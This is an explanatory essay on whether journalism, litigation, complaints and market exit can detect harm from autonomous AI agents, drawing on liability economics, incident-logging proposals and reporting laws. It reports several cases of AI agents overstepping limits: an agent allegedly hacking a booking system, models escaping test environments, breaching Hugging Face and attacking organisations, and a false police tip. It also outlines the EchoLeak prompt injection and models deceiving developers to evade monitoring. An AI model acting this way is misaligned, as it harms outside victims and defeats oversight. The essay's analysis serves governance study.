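# Can Journalism, Lawsuits, Complaints and Market Exit Detect Harm from Autonomous AI Agents?

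## AI agents, the harms they can do, and how societies notice harm

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as browsers, code and accounts, with little human direction. People and companies use agents to shop, write software, answer customers and do routine office work, so an agent's mistakes can harm both its users and strangers. When an ordinary product harms people, the harm mostly comes to light through people outside the firm that made it, as victims complain, reporters investigate, lawyers sue and customers leave. Writers on AI governance disagree about whether harm from agents can be detected in the same ways. Some think it can. Others want the law to require companies to keep records and report incidents. Still others argue that the most capable agents must be safe before release, because society would learn of a failure too late.

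The dispute matters for policy because governments often wait for evidence of harm before they act. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments that act early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. How long governments must wait for evidence depends partly on how well a society's ordinary means of noticing harm work.

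### What agents do and whom they can harm

An agent is usually a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, with software that lets it split a task into steps, store information and operate other programs. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) points out that a chatbot can explain how to run a phishing campaign, which uses fraudulent messages to trick people into giving up passwords, but an agent can run one itself.

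*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 prominent products that met four criteria. Each could do most of a task without continuous user input, make at least three tool calls on its own towards a broad objective, change things on a computer as well as converse, and handle loosely specified instructions. The 30 include chat products such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code, browser agents such as Perplexity Comet, and platforms such as Microsoft Copilot Studio, which businesses use to build agents for their own workflows. Agents' abilities have grown quickly since then. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete coding tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour. By December, agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

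The developer of an agent is the company that trains the model it runs on. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agent and sets its task. An outside victim is someone the agent harms who is not its developer, operator or user. Suppose a debt-collection firm deploys an agent to find debtors and write to them, and the agent confuses a debtor with another man of the same name and emails that man's employer. The firm is the operator, and the man whose employer received the email is an outside victim. He signed no contract, accepted no terms of service and may never learn of the email.

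Some harms from agents are much easier to see than others. In its policy brief on liability, *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), the think tank Interface expects some of them to be more tangible than the harms of other AI systems, because agents act directly on the world, for example by making a wrong purchase or a scam call. Other harms are hard to observe, such as a violated right, a lost job opportunity, or misinformation whose effects appear only over time and across a population. Kolt adds that agents that set prices for competing sellers may learn to collude, and shoppers then pay more without any single event to object to.

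### Four channels, and the difference between leaving and protesting

A feedback channel is one of the four ordinary ways that harm becomes known and costly: journalism, litigation, complaints and market exit. Each depends on someone making an effort. A reporter needs a tip, a document or a victim willing to talk, and an editor who thinks the story is worth the expense. A lawsuit needs a plaintiff, a defendant the plaintiff can name, and usually a loss large enough to justify hiring a lawyer. It can open discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Complaints take less effort, since a person can email the company or fill in a regulator's online form, but a single complaint proves little until someone compares it with others. Market exit occurs when customers, investors or insurers stop dealing with a firm.

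In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways dissatisfied customers respond. They can leave, which he called exit, or protest, which he called voice. Exit costs the firm money, but customers who leave seldom explain why, so managers have to guess why sales fell. Customers who protest tell managers what is wrong. Their protests carry more weight when they could leave, but customers who do leave stop protesting.

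Complaints and lawsuits are forms of voice, and journalism can amplify them. Voice is the only option for an outside victim. The man whose employer received the debt collector's email is not a customer, so he has no business to withdraw, and the firm's paying clients may be content with the agent's work. Investors or insurers could still withdraw because of his injury, but only if they hear about it. Exit also works only if people can recognise a bad performer when they meet it again. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that transact across company boundaries, recommends keeping a record of each agent's past conduct, with the caveat that such a record depends on persistent identity. Without persistent identity, an agent can return under a new name and leave its record behind.

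### From injury to correction

Correcting an injury takes several steps, and a case can stop at any of them. Someone has to notice the injury, judge it wrongful, identify who is responsible, and complain or sue. Then someone, usually a different person, has to add up the reports and act on them.

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981), a well-known account in the sociology of law, divides the middle of this chain into naming, blaming and claiming. In naming, people conclude that an experience has injured them. In blaming, they attribute the injury to the fault of a person or organisation and believe that something might be done about it. In claiming, they take the grievance to the party they hold responsible and ask for a remedy. Blaming thus covers two links of the chain, judging that the injury was wrongful and deciding who was at fault.

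Their main example is asbestos. Shipyard workers who installed insulation used to take it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Asbestosis became an acknowledged disease and a basis for compensation only when the workers began to see their condition as a problem. A sick worker who then held his employer or the manufacturer responsible had moved from naming to blaming.

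Felstiner and colleagues argued that most cases drop out early and that naming may be the critical step. If so, counts of lawsuits and complaints are a poor guide to how much harm exists. They imagined a population exposed to radiation in which 30% will develop cancer, but only 10% know that they are sick. A researcher can infer the missing cases because the effect of the exposure is already known, but a new technology has no such base rate. *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*, a comment in the same journal, states that many unperceived injuries "simply have no hope of being recorded". Olesen and Hammerslev (2021), in *Naming, blaming, claiming*, interviewed Felstiner and his two colleagues about their scheme and called it still highly relevant after forty years.

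Cases drop out at the later steps too. People who blame themselves for an injury are less likely to voice a grievance about it. Lawyers also turn claims away. Felstiner and colleagues cite Stewart Macaulay's finding that lawyers typically persuaded consumers with small claims that the matter was not serious, had no remedy or was not worth pursuing. Even a successful suit may leave the cause of the harm in place, because courts award money for unintentional injuries, while some victims of a defective product may want the manufacturer to change how it makes the product.

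It helps to distinguish between detection, attribution and correction. Detection happens when someone able to act learns that a harm has occurred, and the detection lag is the time from the start of the harm to its detection. Attribution links the detected harm to the agent, operator and developer behind it. Correction means that someone stops the harm, repairs it, or changes the agent or its use so that the harm does not recur. One can happen without another. A bank can detect a fraudulent payment and refund the customer without learning that an agent made the payment. An operator can learn from its own logs that its agent deleted a client's files, which is both detection and attribution, but tell nobody and change nothing.

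### How many reports survive

A small calculation shows how fast cases fall away. The figures are invented for illustration. Suppose a victim notices the harm with probability 0.2. A victim who notices thinks it wrongful with probability 0.5, one who thinks it wrongful can name a culprit with probability 0.3, and one who can name a culprit complains with probability 0.1. The chance that a given victim produces a report is then

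0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.003,

or three in a thousand. If there are *n* victims and each acts independently of the rest, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − 0.003)ⁿ,

which comes to about 26% for 100 victims and 95% for 1,000. Widespread harm can therefore surface even though nearly every victim stays silent.

A single report may not prompt anyone to act, however. If three victims in a thousand complain, and an agency opens an inquiry only after five complaints about the same thing, the chance of an inquiry is about 18% with 1,000 victims and reaches 95% with a little over 3,000. A firm that expects so few victims to complain has little to fear from the rest. The legal economist Steven Shavell gave the chance that a firm will escape suit as one reason to regulate in advance.

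The probabilities multiply, so raising any one of them raises the chance that a given victim files a report by the same factor. If every victim who felt wronged could name the culprit, that chance would rise from 0.003 to 0.01, and the chance of at least one report from 100 victims would rise from 26% to 63%.

All of this rests on the assumption that victims notice or fail to notice independently. Suppose instead that one common cause settles the matter for everybody: in one case out of five the agent leaves a visible trace and every victim notices, and in the other four it leaves none and nobody does. Each victim, taken singly, still notices with probability 0.2 and still reports with probability 0.003. But the chance of at least one report is now

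0.2 × [1 − (1 − 0.015)ⁿ],

where 0.015 is the chance that a victim who has noticed goes on to complain.

| Number of victims | Chance of at least one report if victims notice independently | Chance of at least one report if one cause hides the harm from all or none |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 20% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 20% |

With a shared cause, the figure cannot exceed 20%, however many victims there are. For example, a hiring agent that rejects applicants on a hidden and unlawful ground might send them the same email as every other rejected applicant. Further rejections would not reveal that ground unless somebody collected the outcomes and compared them.

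Dependence between victims can also help them. Felstiner and colleagues describe a Chicago television programme on which a woman told how she had won damages from the police over a strip search during a routine traffic stop. Hundreds of women then telephoned the station with similar stories. One lawsuit and one broadcast had changed how they all saw their own experience, an effect the simple formula leaves out. A security team, an auditor or a reporter may also find a harm before any victim does.

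### Attribution, diffuse victims and speed

Attribution may fail because a victim cannot tell that an agent played any part in the harm, let alone whose agent it was. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the 30 products they examined do not by default disclose to users or third parties that they are AI. The EU's AI Act requires disclosure of AI interaction, but *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that if an attacker can spoof an agent's identity, the person who receives its message cannot determine which system sent it. Even a correctly identified agent has many companies behind it, which Kolt calls the "many hands problem". Kolt warns that those who design and operate an agent might point to its autonomy to escape liability. According to Interface, a victim who sues has to identify a harm, show that a particular actor was responsible, and prove that reasonable care could have prevented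 it.

Some features of agents should make attribution easier. Kolt notes that developers can design agents to record their activities automatically and in detail, which human agents do not do. These records help an outside victim only if someone keeps them and the victim or a court can obtain them. Industry concentration also makes it harder to combine reports. Nearly all the products that Staufer and colleagues indexed rely on three model families, GPT, Claude and Gemini. Complaints about a fault in one family could therefore be scattered across many operators, each of which sees only the complaints it receives.

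Diffuse harm is spread so thinly over many people that few of them have reason to act, because each person's loss may be too small to be worth the trouble of complaining. Price-setting agents would cause this kind of harm if they colluded and added a few pence to every shopping basket.

An agent may act so quickly that it completes a harmful series of actions before anyone knows it has begun. Kolt doubts that human monitoring can keep up with agents that work at superhuman speed and scale. He describes research on using other AI agents as monitors, but these would share the weaknesses of the agents they watch. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* includes cancellation periods for high-value commitments, so that a party can contest or unwind an exploited agreement, "though only at human speed".

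## The case that ordinary institutions are enough

Some scholars and officials think that reporters, courts, complainants and customers can cope with harm from AI agents, given modest help from the law. They do not expect these channels to catch every injury, but they think a society will end up safer if it lets people try a new technology, then notices and corrects what goes wrong, than if it tries to foresee every danger.

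### Trial and error as a route to safety

The political scientist Charles Lindblom set out an early version of this argument in "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959). Under the method considered ideal at the time, policymakers would rank their values, list every option, work out all the consequences and choose the best. Lindblom thought nobody knew enough to do this for a complex problem. He defended what administrators did in practice, which was to compare a few policies that differed slightly from the current one, try one and adjust it. Past experience is some guide to the effects of a small step, and an administrator can usually correct a small mistake before it does lasting damage.

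Lindblom also argued that where people are free to organise, almost every interest has a watchdog, and a harm that one agency overlooks is often another agency's main concern. He did not claim that every watchdog was strong enough. His argument does not easily cover people whom an AI agent harms without their knowledge, because they have no reason to organise.

Aaron Wildavsky, also a political scientist, applied trial and error to technological risk in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, which means coping with unexpected dangers once they appear and learning from them. At its extreme, anticipation becomes "trial without error", a rule that nobody may try anything without first showing that it will do no harm. Wildavsky objected that such a rule gives up the benefits of everything left untried, including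 safety benefits. The same activity often brings both danger and protection. Exercise, for example, raises the risk of a heart attack while a person is running but lowers it overall. People also learn how a technology fails by using it, and many small failures can teach them how to handle a bigger one. A society that spends heavily on guarding against the dangers it expects has less left to deal with unexpected ones. Wildavsky accepted anticipation for dangers that people can predict and know how to prevent.

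OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a looser argument of this kind in October 2026, arguing that the benefits of AI justify accepting some harm (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*). Wildavsky asked for more than benefits that outweigh the harm. He valued small failures for what people learn from them. People must notice a failure to learn from it, so trial and error can make agents safer only if someone detects their errors.

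### Slow adoption and resilience

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, is the fullest recent defence of ordinary institutions. They call AI normal because they expect it to be important but to spread through society over decades, as electricity and the internet did, and because they think people can remain in control of it.

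Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing AI methods from building products with them and from adopting those products. New methods can arrive suddenly, but adoption is slow because workers have to change their habits and firms have to reorganise, and it is slowest where mistakes have serious consequences. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their factories around it, and the gains took nearly 40 years to appear in productivity statistics. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts individuals' behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old. Although 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, their use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that institutions will have time to respond,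 because AI does most of its harm once it is in use.

Much of this evidence concerns organisations that hand decisions over to software, but an individual's agent can also harm a stranger. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. In their second essay for the institute, *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor similarly concede that people who deliberately misuse AI need not wait for organisations to change how they work. Slow adoption may limit how many loan decisions and diagnoses agents make, but it does little to limit what individuals can do with them.

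Narayanan and Kapoor also expect firms to have commercial reasons to be careful, because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and led the industry in safety. Cruise took more risks and was due to close in 2025, and Uber, which had a lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. They attribute much of the difference in commercial success to safety. But Cruise fell behind partly because it lost its licence, so regulators as well as customers punished it. They cite social media as a case where market pressure failed, partly because it is hard to prove that a platform caused a particular harm. They expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media.

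Narayanan and Kapoor rely on resilience for harms that occur anyway. In a 2026 essay, they give the example of the early internet, when worms caused billions of dollars of damage and 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites. Software companies responded by paying outsiders to report flaws, automating their tests and improving how they issued fixes, and nobody had to restrict access to computers. Defenders used the same automated flaw-finding tools as attackers and had better access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the transition was painful and that AI may again favour attackers for a time, leaving schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

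### The rules that Narayanan and Kapoor support

Neither essay defends doing nothing. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor supported:

- transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes AI systems
- requirements to report adverse events
- protection for whistleblowers
- legal protection for researchers
- early warning systems, and more funding for research on AI's risks

They believe these measures would help even if their predictions about AI are wrong. In 2026 they listed transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers (safe harbours) as points of agreement with people who consider AI far more dangerous than they do.

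Narayanan and Kapoor do not trust press coverage alone to show how AI fails, because they think the process by which incidents become news is selective and biased. They raise this objection to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures that draws on news reports.

They oppose "extraordinary" intervention. They consider a measure more extraordinary if it restricts activity because of harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens companies for what other people do with their products, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking through emergency powers. They put voluntary pre-release tests low on this scale. Licences for releasing models and restrictions on freely downloadable models would rank much higher. They argue that rivals can match the leading models within months, so a policy of keeping dangerous AI in few hands would delay wider access only briefly and leave society relying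 on one barrier.

However, their alternative needs a competent government, and they describe the US federal government as bad at this kind of work. By May 2026 they had seen no concrete federal action on transparency, auditing or safe harbours, and some of the institutions they count on did not yet exist.

### The administration's case for liability

The Trump administration has put more weight on lawsuits. On 15 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee that safety depends above all on making AI's creators "liable for what they build and generate" (Wright, 2026, *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*). Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on AI companies to slow down and asked for government support. Bessent accused the companies of seeking a "liability shield". He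 said in an interview that they "can slow down any time they want to" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

David Sacks holds that product liability and market pressure already discipline developers, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Sacks was the White House's AI czar until March 2026 and still advises the president on technology. In a post quoted in Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*, he told developers, "Stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability."

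A company that releases an agent early earns the revenue, while strangers may bear much of the harm, so the company has too little reason to be careful. If courts make it pay for the harm, it will spend more on testing, safeguards or delay as long as each extra dollar saves more than a dollar in expected damages. Officials need not choose the precautions, which is an advantage if the company understands its agent better than they do. The threat of a lawsuit can also change the company's behaviour before anyone is injured.

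An invented example shows what the argument requires. Suppose a company can spend $1 million on tests that cut the chance of an accident from 10% to 2%, and the accident would do $50 million of harm. The tests reduce expected harm from $5 million to $1 million. A company that pays for all the harm it causes saves $4 million and runs the tests. If it expects to pay for only a fifth of the harm, it saves $0.8 million and does better to skip them. In general, a precaution that costs *c* is worth the company's money when

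*q* × (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *H* > *c*,

where *H* is the size of the harm, *p*₀ and *p*₁ are its probabilities without and with the precaution, and *q* is the share of the harm for which the company expects to pay. Here *q* must exceed 25%. Courts could in principle make up for missing claims by awarding more to the victims who do sue, but they would have to know how many others never came forward. Liability therefore deters a company only from harms that it expects someone to discover and trace.

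The legal standard also affects *q*. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. Constantin notes that the EU will apply strict liability to standalone software from 9 December 2026. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that American courts will probably require victims to prove negligence instead. He thinks negligence law can still push developers to test better, as it has in computer security. It is unclear whether current law would make anyone pay for what an agent does on its own, and members of Congress have proposed bills to settle the question.

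Supporters of liability also distrust regulators. In 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy", meaning an attempt to shape the rules in its own favour (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, warned that an agency with power to approve AI products would probably punish companies that were out of political favour. Senator Josh Hawley raised a similar worry at a Senate hearing in 2023 and asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" He compared a broad right to sue to crowdsourcing, because anyone with evidence of harm could bring it to court. On this view, lawsuits help detect harm as well as deter it.

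The AI critic Gary Marcus, who testified at that hearing, answered that litigation can take a decade or more. Hawley replied that the threat of a lawsuit was powerful. In *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) argues for both liability and regulation, as in aviation, and notes that Hawley now supports both.

Some of the administration's opponents also support liability. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), Zephyr Teachout objects that AI companies want immunity from laws against collusion, a regulator of their own and an end to state rules, all of which would free them from existing law. The administration does not rely on lawsuits alone. In a Bloomberg interview relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), Sacks endorsed transparency and audit standards, provided that the auditors were truly independent. *Trump’s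 AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October a White House group called the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm.

### Whether AI moves too fast

Critics reply that trial and error is slow, and that agents may not leave enough time for it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the relevant speed is how fast people give agents important work. If an owner wanted paperclips quickly and a robot stole them, the owner would shut it down, so it would never progress to more consequential tasks. When a task requires superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automated controls and people stay in charge of the overall system. These controls work best when engineers know the danger signs in advance, which is harder with an agent that can take on almost any task.

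Speed is also a problem for regulators. When Marcus told Senator Hawley that lawsuits would be too slow, Hawley asked whether they would be slower than Congress. Bessent and Sacks add that developers can slow down whenever they choose, and liability gives them a reason to. But a developer that slows down alone may lose business to its rivals. Amodei had asked for an antitrust exemption so that competitors could discuss slowing down together, as 凤凰网 explained, and Sacks rejected the request.

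Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their answer could fail. Safety rules would be harder to make work if people adopted AI for consequential tasks too quickly for regulators to intervene in time. They had seen no such case by April 2025, but they recommend tracking how quickly new applications spread.

### What the view has to assume

For ordinary institutions to be enough, early harms from agents must be small, visible, traceable and survivable. Small harms give people a chance to learn before large ones occur. The incidents of 2025 and 2026 would count against this assumption if serious failures occurred without milder ones of the same kind first. Staufer and colleagues found that leading agents rely on a few models. This reliance makes such failures more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that when many products share a model, attackers can exploit one flaw in all of them, much as worms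 spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

A harm is visible here if victims, reporters or customers can find it without the company's help. The four channels would deserve less credit if developers had found most agent incidents through their own staff and logs. The assumption that harms are visible would also be weaker if thinly spread harm on social media had gone on for years without effective complaint. Market exit requires that customers know about the harm and have another provider to switch to. According to 凤凰网, Sacks himself calls the AI industry a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic, which weakens his appeal to market pressure.

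"Courts need not always pierce the black box to assign liability," the law professor Anat Lior told Axios. If a self-driving car runs a red light, she said, a court can infer fault without examining its software. But witnesses can see whose car it was, while an agent's victims often have no such clue to the source of the harm. Data breaches are closely comparable, and if their victims can rarely link a fraud to the company that lost their details, victims of agents will probably struggle to trace harm too.

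Finally, the case assumes that both society and the company responsible survive the harm. A company cannot pay out more than it owns and can insure, so liability gives it little extra reason to avoid a loss ten times that size. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a careless company's eventual bankruptcy would be little comfort if its AI had already done catastrophic damage, which is why they want power over AI spread widely. Bessent cited warnings of a 10% chance of human extinction as grounds for keeping developers liable, but nobody could enforce that liability after extinction. Good evidence that an agent could do irreversible harm in its first serious failure would defeat this assumption, however well the four channels had dealt with smaller harms.

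## The case for required reporting and records

Other writers accept that lawsuits, complaints and press coverage can make AI companies careful, but only if someone has a legal duty to keep records and disclose them. People harmed by a stranger's agent rarely have evidence of it. The operator and the developer have the evidence, in logs that they can often delete and seldom have to show to anyone. These writers want the law to require records of what agents do and reports when agents cause or nearly cause harm, much as breach-notification laws make companies tell customers when hackers steal their data.

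### When the threat of a lawsuit is too weak

The economic argument goes back to *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983), which the *Journal of Legal Studies* published in 1984. Shavell compared making firms pay for harm afterwards with setting safety rules in advance, and gave four conditions for choosing between them. Liability has the advantage where firms know more about their risks than officials do, because it lets firms choose their precautions. It also tends to cost less to administer, since courts act only after an accident, while inspectors must check careful firms too. Rules have the advantage where a firm could do more harm than it could pay for, or where it would probably never be sued.

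Suppose a firm can spend $10 million on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $100 million accident from 20% to 5%. The precaution reduces expected harm by $15 million, so a firm that expects to pay for every accident will take it. If courts hold the firm liable only half the time, it expects to save just $7.5 million and skips the precaution. Double damages would restore the incentive, because a 50% chance of paying $200 million costs the firm as much on average as paying $100 million every time. In general, courts would have to multiply damages by one divided by the chance that the firm has to pay for an accident.

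Double damages do not help if the firm owns only $40 million. Taking the precaution saves such a firm only 15% of $40 million, or $6 million, even if victims always sue and win. That is less than the precaution costs, so the firm skips it. A larger award would change nothing because the victims could not collect it.

Shavell put both problems into one formula in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). A firm chooses how much to spend on care, *x*, so as to minimise

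*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*),

where *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, *q* is the chance of a suit after an accident, *h* is the harm and *y* is what the firm owns. Society does best if the firm minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *h* instead. The firm has too little reason to be careful whenever *q* is below one or *y* is below *h*. Shavell noted that a firm might escape suit because the harm is hard to trace to its source or widely dispersed, and harm from agents is often both.

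Officials who cannot see each firm's risk have to set one safety standard for everybody, which demands too much of the safest firms and too little of the most dangerous. Shavell concluded that a moderate standard combined with liability is often best, because the more dangerous firms then have a reason to exceed the standard. If firms are very unlikely to pay damages, liability adds nothing and regulators have to rely on the rules alone.

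Shavell was writing about safety standards, and a duty to report is a lighter rule. It raises *q* because victims and officials learn of harms they would otherwise have missed or failed to trace. It also gives officials some of the knowledge that only the firm had. But it does not increase the firm's assets, so the firm with $40 million would skip the precaution even if it reported every accident fully. Risks larger than a developer's assets therefore need a further measure, such as compulsory insurance or safety standards.

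### Damages for near misses

Multiplied damages also require someone to be liable. According to Stanciuc, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has warned that current law might hold nobody liable when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it. The main American hacking law, for example, requires proof of intent, and intent is hard to attribute to anyone when an agent acts on its own.

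In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposed a remedy for disasters too large for any company to pay for or insure against. Courts would award punitive damages in smaller cases, where an AI system did harm the developer could pay for but might easily have done far worse. The developer would then pay for the risk of a disaster before one happened, while it could still afford to.

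Suppose that for every disaster costing $100 billion, similar agents cause 20 minor accidents that could have become disasters. Courts could make developers pay the full expected cost of the disaster by adding $5 billion to the damages for each minor accident. If only a quarter of the minor accidents reached court, courts would have to add $20 billion to each award, which might bankrupt the developer.

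Weil's proposal works only if someone detects the near miss. The victim of a minor accident has little reason to sue and may not know how much worse it could have been. The developer's records may be the only evidence, and a developer that faces a $5 billion penalty has a strong reason not to look for near misses or write them down. Courts would also need to know how many near misses occur for each disaster. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI, although mature high-risk industries track them routinely. The proposal therefore depends on good reporting even more than ordinary liability does.

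### What an agent's records would contain

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) make the most detailed proposal for agents. They recommend that developers and operators keep an activity log of all of an agent's inputs and outputs. The log would include the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the web pages the agent read, the reasoning it wrote out, and each action it took, with times and identifiers. It would also cover the software around the model, such as filters and the code that runs the agent's tools, because a fault there can cause an accident even if the model works properly.

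Investigators need this detail because one accident can have several causes. Ezell and colleagues group the causes into faults in how the developer built the system, conditions the agent was working in, and errors in how it handled its task. They apply this scheme to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft fixed. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the agent reveal confidential data. Public notices describe the attack but do not establish whether Copilot mistook the instructions for a user's request or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. Logs of the email, the intermediate prompts and the agent's reasoning could help settle this, though an agent's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its decision.

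Ezell and colleagues propose that a report should, by default, name the exact model and system version, describe the tools, and include log extracts without private information. Developers would keep the full logs and a history of changes to the system for investigators who asked. The version number alone could help a lot, because it would let an authority group complaints about the same model that are now scattered among different operators.

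Logs are useful only if they still exist when someone discovers the harm. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. Some approved customers could arrange for it to keep nothing. An outside victim who discovered an injury after two months could therefore find the evidence gone. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where accidents are more likely or more serious, for example when an agent can spend a user's money.

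The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, kept for at least six months. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on an attack against an agent should contain. They point out that the Act does not specify fields for an agent's use of tools, changes to its memory or delegation to other agents. They would record all three, because an attacker can plant false information in an agent's memory long before that information does any damage. Six months may not be long enough to catch an attacker who does this gradually.

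Sidhu and colleagues found further gaps in the forms that authorities and researchers have drafted. The section on victims in the European Commission's template concentrates on users, which could leave out victims who don't use the system and have the fewest other ways to be heard. Nobody has settled whether a repeated failure counts as one incident or many, or how to count a harm that one model causes through many products.

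Better logs would do more for attribution than for detection. The debt collector's log would show that its agent emailed an employer, but it might not show that the agent had the wrong man. Sidhu and colleagues say that developers and operators may be unable to detect some harms, especially diffuse ones, without reports from the people affected. Automated monitoring misses many incidents even inside companies. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues (2025), in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

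### What the law required by December 2026

According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agent has broken out of a test environment. The main US reporting duties come from state law.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds:

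- someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke deception, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

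The law uses the term "catastrophic risk" only for events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Only the clause on deception can apply before anyone is harmed. Members of the public can also file reports, but only about the same four kinds of incident (text of the law on CounselStack).

New York's RAISE Act has a shorter deadline and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers companies with more than $500 million in revenue, as Caitlin Andrews reported for the privacy association IAPP. Amendments signed in March 2026 brought it into line with California's law and made the state's Department of Financial Services responsible for enforcing it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act now uses California's definition of an incident. An Illinois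 law, SB 315, also takes effect at the beginning of 2027, with a 72-hour deadline and essentially the same definition.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, the EU body that enforces these rules. An incident is serious if it leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law. A separate rule sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. However, the EU has postponed most other duties for these systems until December 2027 or later.

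On 9 October 2026, the Super Intelligence Force demanded that companies report incidents and repair any harm. In a statement that Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, the Force called this "not optional" but named no penalties.

| Duty | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation | In force |
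| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Civil fines | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | 3% of yearly sales | In force, with enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| White House demand | "Immediately" | None stated | Announced 9 October 2026 |

The state laws and the EU rule for general-purpose models place the duty to report on developers, so the debt-collection firm would not have to report its agent's email under any of them. The agent's developer would not have to either, because the email caused far less harm than the level that triggers reporting under these laws.

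The deadlines also don't cover the time it takes to detect an incident. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during testing in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, as Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. A deadline counted from discovery would not have started running until late September. Shortening the time to detection would require a duty to monitor, and Sidhu and colleagues consider the lack of standard monitoring requirements a significant gap.

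### Whether the duties cover internal testing

The false tip was one of several incidents in 2026 that happened while developers were testing their own models. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's models attacked three organisations during tests.

California's law covers internal use in principle. Incident reports must state whether internal use was involved, and developers must send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. The clause on deception excludes only tests designed to provoke deception, so it could apply to a model that deceived its developer during a hacking test. But the threshold is so high that Fischer and Presta found no breakout that had clearly met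 it, and New York and Illinois will have the same threshold.

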